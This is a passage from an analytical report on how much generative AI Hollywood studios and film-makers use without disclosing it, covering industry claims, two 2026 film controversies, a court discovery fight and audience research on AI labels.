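The artist's silence is better evidence than Runway's. The artist gains nothing by claiming to have used AI and could lose work by breaking an agreement. Runway sells AI and benefits if potential customers believe their competitors have already bought it. A vendor that refuses to name films can give that impression without anyone being able to check it. Min herself warned that AI companies were "lying about the capability of their products".

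A vendor's silence is also weak evidence that its client is hiding something. Film contracts commonly give the studio control over publicity, so a vendor would have to keep quiet about even routine work, such as colouring the eyes in *Dune*, if the studio had not approved a press release. Outsiders could not distinguish this from a cover-up. An NDA would be evidence of concealment if it mentioned AI specifically, or if the studio had let the vendor discuss everything except AI.

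TheWrap's *AI Is Still a Dirty Word in Hollywood. That’s the Problem* reports an AI start-up executive's claim that a few high-profile celebrities were working on projects involving the technology but would not discuss it publicly for fear of a backlash. The executive did not want the company named. This is among the weakest evidence in the dispute, because an unnamed person with a commercial interest in AI is describing the motives of other unnamed people, whose projects were unfinished and might have been secret anyway.

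The actor and director Natasha Lyonne, who co-founded an AI studio, spoke on the record. According to TheWrap's summary of her argument in New York magazine, she asked why she should not use AI if all the major studios did. She may well be right about the studios, but she had a motive to believe it, because her own use of AI would look much less controversial if everyone else was quietly doing the same.

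### Calling it "machine learning"

Lila Shapiro found that some people in the film industry say "machine learning" instead of "AI". The phrase sounds more technical and less threatening, though it is often accurate. The *Dune* team used the phrase in the film's production notes, so they were not hiding the technique.

The phrase is misleading when it covers a tool that generates part of the picture. Every image generator is built with machine learning, so a studio could truthfully use the phrase to describe a wholly generated shot.

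Kennedy's group had a similar difficulty drawing the line. Its first category, "Utility Techniques & Embedded AI", covers software that removes noise, sharpens an image, separates sounds or traces an actor's outline. According to the document, the tools in this category are generally used for tasks that have a correct answer, as tracing an outline does. But the category also includes removing wires and "inpainting", which means filling a hole in the picture. When software erases the wire holding up a stuntman, it has to fill in the sky or wall behind him. It can copy that background from another frame if one shows it, but otherwise it has to make something up.

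Viewers are unlikely to feel cheated by a few inches of digitally created wall. But the same technique can remove a parked car or an unwanted extra, and at some point these changes are no longer repairs. A production that reported only its "generative AI" could leave out all of these edits in good faith.

Work on faces raises the same problem. Fast Company Middle East reported that studios had begun using AI to soften actors' laugh lines and clean up imperfections noticed only after the shoot. Viewers might not notice the changes. Retouching done by hand was also meant to go unnoticed, and studios did not usually announce it.

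### Requests that nobody writes down

Lila Shapiro told *The Story* that the 2023 strikes had largely settled what employers could force people to do. She said much of the pressure to use AI was now informal and off the record, and that it came from people lower down the production chain who were short of time.

A studio's denial that it used AI is weaker evidence if its executives don't know what their staff are doing. Suppose a studio bans generated images in its art department, but a junior coordinator preparing for a morning meeting asks an illustrator to run a few ideas through an image generator, and the illustrator does. The head of the studio could then sincerely tell a reporter that the film used no AI. The statement would be false, even though nobody at the top had lied or concealed anything.

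When work is scarce, an artist can't easily refuse or report such a request. Min said people she knew were sharing posts from effects workers who were weeks away from losing their homes. A studio might prefer not to ask too many questions, and if so, "don't ask, don't tell" would be a fair description. But the informal requests would happen whether or not the studio encouraged them, and telling which is the case takes evidence from inside its management.

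### Are the studios lying?

Min has made the most direct accusation. "Studios are lying about how much they're using it," she said in an interview published by Business Insider. Landymore reported the interview more widely in *Hollywood Is Lying to Everyone About How Much AI They're Using*. Min also accused creative people of falsely denying that they used AI. No Film School reports that she described "don't ask, don't tell" attitudes to AI in entertainment about six months before The Economist's source used the same phrase.

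Min is better placed to know than most commentators. She edited The Hollywood Reporter before founding her company, and her colleague Rushfield disclosed in August that she had attended Kennedy's off-the-record meetings on AI with studio executives and Oscar-winning film-makers. She could have heard studios' private accounts of their own AI use there and been unable to repeat them. That would explain why she sounded so sure but named no film in the published quotations. This is a guess, however, and readers still have no evidence beyond her word.

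"Lying" is also a stronger word than her examples require. To lie about using AI, a studio has to falsely deny it, and the quotations do not identify any such denial. They fit a looser meaning, that companies let people believe they use less AI than they do. She may have meant something like this, since she told Business Insider that everyone was lying "just a little bit".

Min's most specific claim was that she could say "with some certainty" that every film nominated for best picture in 2026 had used AI in its production. She did not define AI in the published remarks. If it includes software that reduces noise or traces outlines, it would be surprising if any nominee had avoided it. The claim would be remarkable, and would need evidence for each nominee, if she meant generated images in the finished film. A studio could therefore accept the claim as it applies to such software but deny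 using generated images.

Belloni's interview offers smaller but more concrete evidence. He said of Ben Affleck, "I barely knew he had an AI company until he sold it." Belloni has covered Hollywood for decades and often writes about AI, yet he had hardly heard of a company that belonged to one of the world's best-known actors and that Netflix bought for more than half a billion dollars. This suggests that a great deal of AI development can go on in Hollywood without reporters noticing. It doesn't mean anyone hid the company from him, since private companies often work quietly before they have a product to sell.

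Belloni said that animation producers were already automating work and eliminating jobs, but that the makers of films produced in California by a very labour-intensive process "haven't used AI to the extent that they maybe could". One would not expect this if everyone were secretly using AI as much as possible.

### How many artists have been asked?

The most often quoted figure comes from a poll of artists by Reid Southen, a film concept artist and critic of image generators. Nearly half of about 800 respondents said someone had asked them to use AI as reference or to touch up its output, Lila Shapiro reported in 2025.

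The percentage is unreliable because the artists chose whether to answer. For example, 400 artists in a population of 1,600 might have received such a request. If all 400 were annoyed enough to answer the poll, but only a third of the other 1,200 answered, half of the 800 answers would be yes, although the true share is a quarter. The poll could also underestimate the share if artists who had accepted AI work were embarrassed to admit it. Southen's public opposition to image generators makes an overestimate more likely, because artists with a grievance about AI are more likely to follow him.

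The poll also combined two requests that have different implications for disclosure. Repairing a generated image for the screen puts much more AI into a film than looking at one before painting something new. The artists reported what people had asked them to do, and some may have refused. Concept artists also work on video games and advertisements, so some of the requests may not have been for films.

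The number of artists who reported such a request is more useful than the percentage. Unless many of the answers were false or duplicated, several hundred artists had received one by mid-2025. That is far too many for a few producers to account for, though it doesn't show what share of films was affected.

The Los Angeles Times's count of job adverts is no substitute, because it shows what studios planned to do with AI rather than what they did on a film. A union could do better by choosing members at random and asking each about their most recent production. It could ask which tasks involved AI, who requested it, and whether anyone told them to keep quiet about it. The last question would provide direct evidence about concealment, which Southen did not ask about.

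### What do Netflix's 300 titles count?

Netflix volunteered the largest figure. In its quarterly report of 16 July 2026, it said it had used generative AI on roughly 300 titles in the first half of the year. According to *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026* (Lang, 2026), most of the work was in post-production, but it ran "from concept and pre-visualization through post and delivery".

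That range makes the total hard to interpret. A documentary series with 17 minutes of altered footage counts as one title, and apparently a drama might count too if its director tried out camera angles with generated pictures and then threw them away. The wording that Lang quotes sets no minimum amount of AI work and leaves unclear whether all 300 titles were finished or some were still being planned. Nobody can work out from it how much generated material subscribers have watched.

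Netflix named three of the titles, *Glory*, *Brasil 70* and *The American Experiment*, which is about one in a hundred. It has since discussed *Cliff Booth* as well, but viewers of nearly all the others cannot tell from the announcement that AI was involved. This is the clearest evidence of unannounced use on a large scale, and it comes from the company itself. The use is only partly secret, though, because Netflix made the total available to investors and journalists.

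Netflix also had a reason to report a large number, because it was telling shareholders that AI would make its spending go further. If it stretched the definition, it probably did so to include more titles. Min's claim that studios understate their use of AI may still be true of what they tell audiences, but the 300 titles are a poor example of it.

The missing names matter most in animation. Lang points out that all three productions Netflix named were live action. In May, Cartoon Brew, the trade site Lang writes for, had found job adverts for INKubator, a Netflix unit that the company described as a "GenAI-native animation studio". After the story appeared, Netflix said that it saw the unit as an "artist-led animation incubator", and that films from its main animation studio would keep using traditional techniques. Lang thought the figure of 300 might make some people doubt this. The figure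 is consistent with Netflix's statement, since all 300 could be live action, but Netflix has not provided a list of titles that would settle the matter.

INKubator is a rare case in which a change of label is on the public record. Netflix's job adverts for the unit were aimed at people who might want to work with generative AI. When it later responded to a story in a publication read by animators, it chose to emphasise the artists. Both descriptions could be accurate, and Netflix could not have concealed the unit's use of AI because it had already advertised it.

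### The case that the silence is ordinary

Studios have never published lists of the software they use to make films, and hardly any viewers ask which programs editors used to cut the picture or clean up the dialogue. One view is that critics have singled out AI and treated a normal lack of disclosure as secrecy.

Kennedy's group writes of embedded tools in its framework, "Most productions already use these techniques without flagging it as 'AI use'". The group's explanation is that until recently nobody needed to make the distinction. Its members have included studio executives, so this is close to an industry admission that unannounced use is normal. The group also wants the public to worry less about such tools, which gives it a reason to stress how common they are. But many of the features it lists are in programs anyone can buy, so the claim does not depend on the group's honesty.

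Some observers doubt that studios are hiding much AI use. Briefly's *No, Matthew McConaughey, AI Actors Are Not Coming for Your Oscar* excerpts a column whose writer complains of constantly hearing that everyone in Hollywood makes films with generative AI, although the evidence on screen is "scant". The writer blames a "hype machine" fed by enormous investment, and accepts that AI has a place behind the scenes, "undetected and unpublicized". The AI footage that Netflix, Jon Erwin and Steven Soderbergh have acknowledged makes it harder to call the on-screen evidence scant, though it amounts to minutes in films and series that run for hours.

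In 2025 Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the chief negotiator of SAG-AFTRA, also saw the studios as cautious about AI. His view deserves some weight because his union had recently been on strike over the technology and had no obvious reason to flatter the employers. But a performers' union would mainly hear about AI copies of actors, and would be much less likely to hear about AI-generated storyboards.

An ordinary delay in disclosure can also look like secrecy. *The Eternaut* reached Netflix at the end of April 2025, but Ted Sarandos did not reveal that its building collapse was AI-generated until July, more than two months later and after Lila Shapiro's investigation had appeared. Netflix then presented the shot as an achievement. A journalist who had discovered it in June could have called it hidden, but that would have looked like an exaggeration a month later.

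Habit is a good explanation for why studios don't disclose AI noise reduction, since they may never have listed their software. It is a much weaker explanation when someone redraws a generated image to disguise its origin, because studios have long been happy to talk about their concept artists. A producer who pays an artist for this work so that the image will pass for original is concealing the use of AI.

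Saying nothing about AI is also becoming less neutral as other film-makers begin to advertise that they didn't use it. The 2024 film *Heretic* ended with a statement that its makers had used no generative AI, and the credits of Vince Gilligan's series *Pluribus* included the line "This show was made by humans." Kennedy's group notes that subcontractors on projects like these still have to decide, project by project, what to do about the AI features appearing in their standard tools. The group does not say that anyone broke the promise in the credits. But a producer who makes such a promise has to know what every vendor's software did, and informal requests and NDAs make that difficult to find out.

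### Could a court make the studios say more?

A lawsuit may produce better evidence than interviews. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, an AI image company, for copyright infringement, and Midjourney has demanded documents about the studios' own use of AI. Belloni thought the studios should have expected this demand. He told WIRED that anyone who sues gives the other side access to their documents.

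On 15 June 2026 a magistrate judge in California ordered the three studios to hand over some of this information. According to Atkins (2026), in *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*, the judge rejected Midjourney's broader requests as irrelevant or as covered by a privilege that protects work done to prepare for a case. The main limit, according to Сизов (2026) in *Midjourney*, a Ukrainian report on the dispute, is that the studios must disclose their use of generative AI only where it led to "consumer-facing" video and images.

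This limit excludes much of what insiders describe, because storyboards, pitch images and rough pictures that an illustrator later redraws are not meant for consumers. On 29 June, Midjourney asked the court to lift the limit, giving internal storyboards and ideas for films as examples of what it wanted to see. It argued that the missing documents could show whether the studios were privately doing what they were suing Midjourney for. It also wants every prompt that the studios have entered into Midjourney's software.

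Grant (2026) reports in *Midjourney strikes back* that the filing goes further, accusing the studios of the "unlicensed download and copying of millions of images". The accusation is unproven, and Midjourney, as the defendant, has a strong interest in making the studios look like hypocrites. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, has called the demands a "fishing expedition". The studios' resistance does not prove that they are hiding something embarrassing, since companies routinely fight to keep internal papers from the people they are suing.

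District Judge John Kronstadt heard Midjourney's argument for broader discovery from the studios in Los Angeles on 17 August and questioned the limits on it, according to Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (2026). Even if Midjourney gets wider access, the public would normally see only what the lawyers later use in open court or in an unsealed filing. Each side normally gives its documents to the other side's lawyers, often under a confidentiality order.

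## What happens when a film's AI use is discovered?

In the summer of 2026, people at early screenings of two low-budget American comedies noticed images that looked AI-generated. Both directors gave explanations that were discredited within days.

### *Ice Cream Man*

Eli Roth, the director of *Hostel*, made the horror comedy *Ice Cream Man* through his own company, The Horror Section, and promoted it as free of studio interference. In the story, children who eat a stranger's ice cream see an old-fashioned black-and-white cartoon on their phones, and it turns them into killers.

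Suspicion about *Ice Cream Man* began on Reddit, where a horror forum user called the film a "trainwreck" and reported "excessive use of AI", according to The A.V. Club. Lang (2026) reported in *Eli Roth Confirms GenAI Use In ‘Ice Cream Man’ Animated Sequences* that viewers pointed to the cartoon and an illustrated flashback about the villain's origins. The credits also listed Dark Half, a company that specialises in AI visual effects.

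On Monday 3 August, four days before the American release, the entertainment site Polygon published an interview in which Roth explained the cartoon. "I have an animation background, and I drew it," he said. He said he drew the repeating cycles of movement and the frames he wanted. Animators then made the motion more fluid, and another artist added jitter to suit the period. Roth modelled the cartoon on a Mickey Mouse short from 1929.

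On Tuesday he sent Polygon a new statement, which began "I misspoke". He now said AI accounted for "a very small portion of a few scenes" and had helped bring his vision to life, but he did not say which scenes. Polygon asked Roth and Dark Half for more detail, but neither had replied when Lang wrote about the case the next day.

Lang called the two accounts completely conflicting, though both could be partly true. Roth might have drawn some frames and had software fill in the movement between them. But he had said animators did that work, and "misspoke" makes little sense unless some of what he said about the cartoon was wrong. His first account therefore amounts to a denial of AI use, although the published quotations never include the words "no AI". The production made little effort to hide the use, since it listed an AI company in the credits.

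It is still unclear how much AI the film contains. William Jones, who reviews horror for a fan site, alleged in 1428 Elm's *Eli Roth admits he lied* (2026) that AI had also produced entire shots, sets and pieces of production design. Jones seems to have relied on what he could see on screen. Roth offered no more evidence for describing the AI use as "a very small portion".

Jones accused Roth of lying to protect the film's image as an independent underdog, called the use of models trained on old cartoons "theft", and thought the film was awful anyway. In a second article, 1428 Elm's *How Ice Cream Man proves AI is antithetical to horror and cinema* (2026), he argued that the technology itself was opposed to creative success. Others complained about laziness, and Fear (2026) used one such remark as a headline, *That's not horror, that's just giving up*.

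Some critics minded less. In the review *Ice Cream Man*, Abrams (2026) listed the "glaring use of AI-generated art" and the children's swearing among several things apparently meant to annoy people, but still found the film a fun enough way to waste time.

### Did the admission sink the film?

*Ice Cream Man* took $2.12 million from 1,592 cinemas in the United States and Canada on its first weekend, according to The Numbers' box-office page *Ice Cream Man (2026)*. The next weekend it took $231,000, a fall of 89%. Some of that fall came from the film showing in only 660 cinemas, but takings per cinema also fell by 74%.

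By late August, *Ice Cream Man* had sold about $6 million of tickets worldwide, slightly more than half of them abroad. Its budget was $5.5 million, according to 1428 Elm's *Eli Roth's Ice Cream Man flops at the box office* (2026). Cinemas keep a large share of ticket sales, and the budget did not include marketing, so the film very probably lost money in cinemas.

Critics disliked the film even before Roth's admission. Bibbiani (2026), in *'Ice Cream Man' Review*, published on the Monday evening in Los Angeles, complained that the film ran out of shock value almost immediately. The A.V. Club wrote that critics were already giving it "a shellacking" when it reported Roth's change of story.

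On the review site Rotten Tomatoes, only 25% of 125 critics and 46% of audience members with verified ratings were favourable to *Ice Cream Man*. The site's summaries mention the gore, the poor script and the lack of direction, but not AI. Even Jones listed the film's quality as the first cause of its failure and said AI made matters worse.

The film had no American weekend before the admission, so its American results before and after cannot be compared directly. The early reviews also don't reliably show how the film would have been received without the controversy, because critics had already seen the AI images and may have disliked them without knowing or caring how Roth made them.

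### *Stop! That! Train!*

Two months earlier, another AI dispute involved *Stop! That! Train!*, a spoof disaster film that critics liked. It stars RuPaul and performers from *RuPaul's Drag Race*, and Adam Shankman shot it in 19 days. Gloria Cook, a film-maker and effects artist, saw it at a New York festival in late May and posted a one-star review on Letterboxd, a social network for film fans. Star Observer reported that she called it "one of the most conspicuous uses of AI" she had seen in a film.

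The A.V. Club's *Stop! That! Train! director says Stop! Those! AI! Accusations!* sets out Cook's case, though she said she could not be sure of it. The number and size of the train's windows changed in the trailer. Acme AI & FX had top billing among the effects companies in the end credits. The film's page on IMDb, an online credits database, listed 26 compositors, who combine images, but no computer-graphics artists, who build them.

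In early June Shankman denied using generative AI, saying there were "ZERO shots conceived by AI". His full statement, in TheWrap's *‘Stop! That! Train!’ Director Adam Shankman Denies Use of Generative AI* (2026), adds that "not one job was taken out of human hands". TheWrap allowed that Acme might have worked only on pre-visualisation or something similar, in which case its AI work might not appear on screen at all.

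But before he posted the denial, Shankman had given an interview to a Canadian LGBTQ magazine, published as Xtra's *‘Stop! That! Train!’ director Adam Shankman says the movie used AI*. He said that some of the windows were AI, that what passed outside them was "mostly AI", and that there were one or two AI shots of the train. So he had some idea of what his vendor had done. The word "conceived" in his denial may have been accurate, but his claim that human hands had made every shot is hard to reconcile with the interview.

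On 10 June the distributor, Bleecker Street, gave Xtra a narrower account, saying the effects team had used AI tools in three moments. It said the team had adjusted the angle of real footage outside the windows in one shot, which is much less than Shankman's "mostly AI". The team had also fitted the computer-generated train onto "2 frames" of live-action footage. The company may have meant two shots, since two frames last a twelfth of a second at cinema speed.

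The distributor's account also suggests that Cook was right partly for the wrong reason. If artists built the train with conventional computer graphics, as Bleecker Street said, then the list on IMDb had left them out. An incomplete list of credits is weak evidence that AI did the uncredited work, and the name of an AI company near the top of the credits was much better evidence of AI use.

The A.V. Club later accused Shankman of having, at best, "lied by omission", and repeated Cook's complaint that AI had done work that could have gone to a queer artist. These criticisms did little harm to the film's reviews. On Rotten Tomatoes, 85% of critics and 79% of verified audience members rated *Stop! That! Train!* favourably.

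The film took $2.02 million in its first weekend, according to The Numbers' *Stop! That! Train! (2026)*, almost exactly what *Ice Cream Man* later took in its own, though from about 430 fewer cinemas. Takings per cinema fell by 58% on the second weekend, against 74% for Roth's film. It finished with $4.03 million in the United States and Canada, while Roth's film had taken about $2.8 million by mid-August. Both directors had given misleading accounts shortly before their films opened, so the difference probably owes more to what audiences thought of the films. The comparison is rough, however, because a drag comedy with an established television following and a gory horror film draw different crowds.

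### Three earlier cases

Shankman and Roth could have learned from earlier disputes in which the makers did not deny using AI. Marvel's series *Secret Invasion* began on Disney+ in June 2023, during the writers' strike, with opening titles of shifting green faces. The director, Ali Selim, told Polygon that AI had generated them and that the effect suited a story about shape-shifting aliens. Artists protested, including some who had worked on the series. Method Studios, the vendor, said the tools had not replaced anyone's job, and the titles stayed in the series.

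*Late Night with the Devil*, an Australian horror film presented as a lost 1970s talk show, had AI-generated art in its "we'll be right back" cards. Viewers noticed, and some called for a boycott as the American release approached in March 2024. The directors, Colin and Cameron Cairnes, told Variety that they had experimented with AI for three still images and then edited them further. The film earned about $2.8 million in its opening weekend, a record for its distributor, IFC Films.

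The public learned that *The Brutalist* had used AI on its Hungarian dialogue from the film's editor, Dávid Jancsó, who volunteered it in an interview with the trade site RedShark News in January 2025, while awards voters were deciding. Jancsó, a native Hungarian speaker, had recorded his own voice for the software to help with the hardest sounds. The director, Brady Corbet, responded that the software had refined certain vowels and letters in the Hungarian lines only, and that the performances were entirely the actors' own. He also denied that AI had designed the buildings of the film's fictional architect, and said artists had drawn them by hand. In March the film won three Oscars, including best actor for Adrien Brody.

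| Title | First public account of the AI | Reviews | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Secret Invasion* (2023) | The director explained it as the series began | Mixed | Artists protested, and the titles stayed |
| *Late Night with the Devil* (2024) | The directors confirmed it after viewers noticed | Very good | Calls for a boycott, then a record opening for IFC Films |
| *The Brutalist* (2024) | The editor volunteered it | Very good | A row in awards season, then three Oscars |
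| *Stop! That! Train!* (2026) | The director admitted some to a magazine, then issued a denial | Good | Complaints about dishonesty and lost work; a $2.0 million opening |
| *Ice Cream Man* (2026) | The director said he drew the cartoon | Poor | Accusations of lying; a $2.1 million opening and a steep fall |

It is too early to see any effect on the careers of the two 2026 directors. Roth is also less exposed than most directors because he owns The Horror Section, the company that makes his films. When the story broke, the company was planning to release another film, with the rapper Snoop Dogg, later in the year.

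### How people find out

Viewers usually first notice something that looks wrong. In *The Fight Over Whether the 'Humankind 2' Trailer Is Slop*, which covers a dispute over a video-game trailer, Hawking (2026) recalls that spotting AI video was once as simple as counting fingers. Generators have since improved, and Hawking now recognizes their footage because it looks too crisp and too real. But he considers "you know it when you see it" a dangerous standard when customers already suspect almost everything.

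The standard is also unreliable because conventional effects contain mistakes too. A train can gain a window between shots because an AI generator started from scratch for each one, or because a hurried artist used the wrong model of the train. The suspicions about *Ice Cream Man* and *Stop! That! Train!* turned out to be at least partly right, but that is to be expected of famous cases, since accusations that come to nothing seldom get further coverage.

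Credits are more useful because they give a reporter something definite to ask about. They show which companies worked on a film but rarely what each one did, and many vendors offer both AI and conventional effects. In both 2026 cases, it helped that the vendor was known for AI. If a big effects house used the same tools on a studio film, its name in the credits would not arouse suspicion, which may be one reason both exposures involved small independent productions. The two disputes could also lead producers to conclude that it is safer to leave an AI vendor's name out of the credits.

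Crew interviews have produced the most precise information. Jancsó and Selim described a particular tool or sequence, and Shankman was more specific with a friendly interviewer than in his own statement. None of the three seems to have expected a scandal. People who expect one can keep quiet, and non-disclosure agreements require many crew members to.

None of the five disputes depended on a leak, though leaks can reveal work that never reaches the screen. The closest thing to a leak in 2026 was Bloomberg's early report on David Fincher and InterPositive, which gave people a reason to suspect AI when they saw the flaws in *Cliff Booth*.

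The software can also leave traces. Some image generators record their use in the file, and some add an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the picture that a detector can read. But a viewer never receives the original file. Editors cut the shot into a sequence, artists adjust its colour and lay other images over it, and the studio exports a new master copy that a streaming service compresses again. The written record seldom survives this. A watermark might, but not every generator adds one, and testing for it requires the right detector. These traces are more likely to help a vendor or a court that has the working files.

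### Uses that no viewer could find

Viewers can't spot AI in pitch art, storyboards or anything else that stays off the screen. Script ideas are no easier to trace. If a writer takes a plot twist from a chatbot and puts it into their own words, the scene is the same as if the writer had thought of it alone.

Some finished work is just as hard to detect. Masks are not visible in the finished picture, and nobody watching *Dune: Part Two* could tell whether an artist or CopyCat had coloured a particular eye. Hungarian speakers impressed by Brody's vowels might have credited his dialect coach or the sound editor. In each case the AI copies a result that people already knew how to achieve, so even a close inspection of the film would not show which method the crew had used. Only someone who was there or had seen the production's own files could tell.

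How AI use is discovered affects what the public believes about AI in films. Viewers can spot a cartoon that moves strangely or a train with too many windows, but they miss good masking, good sound work and any AI work on the script. The exposed films are therefore a poor sample of films made with AI. They contain more visible AI imagery, and probably more clumsy imagery, than the rest.

### Were people angry about the AI, the denial or the result?

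People object to AI even when nobody has lied about it. Selim explained its use in the *Secret Invasion* titles at once, and artists were still furious. Jancsó was also candid about its use in *The Brutalist*, and people objected even though the film's quality was not in doubt. The objectors in both cases worried that software would replace artists or that companies had trained it on artists' work without permission, and honesty from film-makers doesn't resolve either concern.

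After Shankman and Roth reversed their denials, much of the commentary questioned their honesty, an issue that had hardly come up with *Secret Invasion*. Each correction also prolonged the story by prompting new articles. It is less clear that lying reduced either film's ticket sales. *Late Night with the Devil*, whose makers issued no such denial, opened better than both, but it also had better reviews and came out two years earlier.

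Jones, the fan-site critic, believed that the AI would have been "a devastating blow" to the integrity of *Ice Cream Man* even if Roth had been upfront and the film had been good. The closest real example is *The Brutalist*, which had excellent reviews and an editor who spoke openly about its use of AI. The blow to that film was not devastating, since Academy members gave its leading actor an Oscar for a performance that AI had slightly altered. But adjusting a few vowels is a much smaller intervention than generating a cartoon on which the plot depends, so Jones could still be right about films that use AI more heavily.

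*Ice Cream Man* does not settle the argument, because its AI images, its director's false account and its poor reviews all reached the public in the same week. *Stop! That! Train!* avoided poor reviews but still combined AI images with a false account. Neither case shows how many people stayed at home because of AI, as opposed to how many complained about it online. Measuring that requires audience surveys. The exposures also tend to link AI with poor quality, because people often discover its use through a visible flaw. Jancsó's use of AI on vowels is the exception, and the public knows about it only because he chose to discuss it.

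## Do audiences avoid films made with AI?

More than a third of Americans tell pollsters that AI would make them less interested in a film, but it is much less clear how many would decide not to see it. When researchers show people the same work with and without an AI label, the label usually lowers the ratings a little. But in an experiment that put people's own money at stake, the label made no detectable difference to what they would pay.

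### What people tell pollsters

The newest figures come from National Research Group (NRG), a research firm that works for the entertainment industry. TheWrap published them on 19 November 2026 in an article about Generation Z, roughly those born between 1997 and 2012. *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026) begins with a 22-year-old from Nashville who noticed the AI-generated cartoon in *Ice Cream Man* and found it "really off-putting".

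Nearly two-thirds of Gen Z respondents to an NRG survey thought it unacceptable to create main characters with AI, according to a Russian summary, Фильм Про's *Поколение Z против «ИИ-помоев»*. Respondents were also suspicious of AI in posters and trailers. But 39% had some interest in films with AI elements, a higher share than among millennials or Generation X. The summary gives no sample size or question wording, so its figures are best read alongside an earlier, better-documented NRG survey.

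For *2026 In the Frame* (2026), a report by NRG and TheWrap, NRG surveyed 3,500 American entertainment consumers aged 13 to 64 in November 2025. It asked whether they would be more or less interested in something if they found out that it "had been created, in part, by AI". For a film, 28% said more interested, 36% said less, and 36% chose "No impact / No interest anyway". The answers for television series were almost the same.

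TheWrap wrote that the largest group tended to say AI would have no impact on their interest. For films, though, that group tied with the people who would be less interested. The no-impact group also includes people who did not want to see the film anyway, and their indifference to AI should not reassure a studio.

"Created, in part, by AI" could describe a film that used AI only to recolour a few eyes or one that used it to write the script. NRG got clearer answers when it asked the same people about specific uses of generative AI. The table leaves out those who were unsure.

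| Use of generative AI in films and series | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Special effects | 62% | 26% |
| Correcting colour or enhancing footage | 62% | 26% |
| Stunt doubles | 52% | 34% |
| Posters, trailers and other marketing | 51% | 37% |
| Extras in crowd scenes | 51% | 36% |
| Designing costumes, sets or props | 50% | 37% |
| Background music | 49% | 38% |
| Editing a script written by a human | 49% | 38% |
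| De-ageing or altering an actor's face | 42% | 44% |
| Copying the voice of a dead actor or celebrity | 35% | 51% |
| Writing a script from scratch | 29% | 58% |
| Playing a main character | 24% | 64% |

Studios talk freely about the uses at the top of the table and hardly ever about AI-written scripts. One would expect this if they feared a backlash, but the survey results could also reflect people getting used to the kinds of AI they hear most about. De-ageing fits the pattern less well, because film-makers have publicised it even though slightly more people reject it than accept it. About a quarter of respondents object even to AI effects, so announcing any use of AI would displease some people.

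In 2025, 64% of respondents across all age groups rejected an AI main character, about the same share as among Gen Z in 2026. Young viewers seem no more hostile to AI main characters than anyone else.

A second research company, Luminate, found a similar order of preferences. In its *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026), more respondents were comfortable than uncomfortable with AI for sound effects (by 11 percentage points), visual effects (10), animation (7) and dubbing (2). For most other uses, more were uncomfortable, and replacing actors with digital replicas or AI-generated performers caused the most discomfort. About a third of respondents were indifferent throughout.

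The results by age are harder to explain. Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (July 2026) found that people aged 55 and over were the most negative about AI in every medium, while those aged 13 to 17 were positive about it in every medium. Yet 18- to 24-year-olds were far more negative than 13- to 17-year-olds, and their net interest in films and series with AI-written scripts was 58 points lower.

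Generation Z includes most of both groups, so NRG's figure of 39% may average two sets of people with opposite views. But such a sudden change at 18 is surprising and could partly reflect how the survey recruited teenagers. Luminate also reported in April that interest in AI-written films and series fell in every generation between May and November 2025, with some of the steepest falls among the young. Given the finding about older viewers, NRG may have underestimated opposition in the whole audience, because it questioned nobody over 64.

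Both polling companies asked people about AI on its own. Someone choosing a film also considers the story, the stars, the price and what their friends want to see, and may never learn whether the crew used AI. People can also tell a pollster they object to AI without having to skip a film they want to see.

### What an AI label does to ratings

Experiments can isolate the effect of telling people that AI made a work. Researchers show everyone the same work but tell only some of them, chosen at random, that AI made it. Any difference between the groups' average ratings must then come from what people were told or from chance.

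The experiment closest to choosing a film found no effect from knowing that AI was involved. Crosby and McKenzie (2025), in *The reel deal?*, asked 500 Americans to rate AI-generated film pitches, each with a synopsis, director, leading cast, genre, age rating and running time. The half who knew about the AI expected to enjoy the films about as much as the other half did, and were about as likely to say they would watch them. The two economists cautioned in Stuff (2025) that participants had judged ideas, not finished films. Participants had probably assumed that human directors and actors would do most of the creative work.

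Experiments on writing have found a penalty for disclosed AI use, though it took many participants to establish. Raj, Berg and Seamans first reported, in *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), that disclosing AI had no meaningful effect on how people rated creative content. Once they had completed 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, they reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* that people rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI model had written it or helped a human write it. Michigan Ross, a business school, puts the average fall at 6.2%.

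A small experiment can easily miss a penalty of this size. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 Americans one of two very short stories, both written by the AI model Claude. Participants saw a human author's name, Claude's name, or no name. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with the human name and 4.52 with Claude's. The difference was not statistically significant, but it amounts to a fall of about 4%, close to the average in the larger set of experiments. With roughly 85 people in each group, the experiment was too small to reliably detect an effect of that size. The result is also compatible with no penalty, since the stories without a name scored lowest, at 4.37.

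The label had a much bigger effect on how much work people thought had gone into the story. A typical estimate was 148 minutes for the human author and 6 minutes for Claude, and people who guessed a longer time tended to enjoy the story more. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a review of earlier research, also lists effort among the things people value in a work, along with a genuine connection to its maker. If perceived effort explains the penalty, it should be smaller for most films, because viewers know that a film like *Dune: Part Two* takes a lot of work to make.

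Audiences' reactions probably also depend on what AI is used for. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024), ratings of essays and stories fell most when people learned that AI had helped generate new content. Similarly, people in the surveys accept AI colour correction more readily than an AI-written script.

Evidence on pictures and moving images is similar, though none of it involves a whole film. In *Where does the bias begin?*, people rated artworks 4.67 for interest when they were labelled as AI-made and 4.90 when they were labelled as human-made. Giving people clues to a work's meaning raised interest by 0.56, more than twice as much as the AI label lowered it. The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* describes an experiment in which people reported stronger emotions in response to the same video art or music when they believed the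 artist was human.

Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes an experiment in which Chen, Wang and Hao showed 479 people on a Chinese survey platform a screenshot of a short product video, with or without a headline saying that AI had generated it. The headline lowered the video's perceived quality but raised people's stated intention to engage with it, perhaps because AI was still somewhat novel. A film that advertises its AI might also attract curious viewers, but people who would engage with a free video lasting a few seconds out of curiosity may not buy a cinema ticket for the same reason.

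### The label or the work itself?

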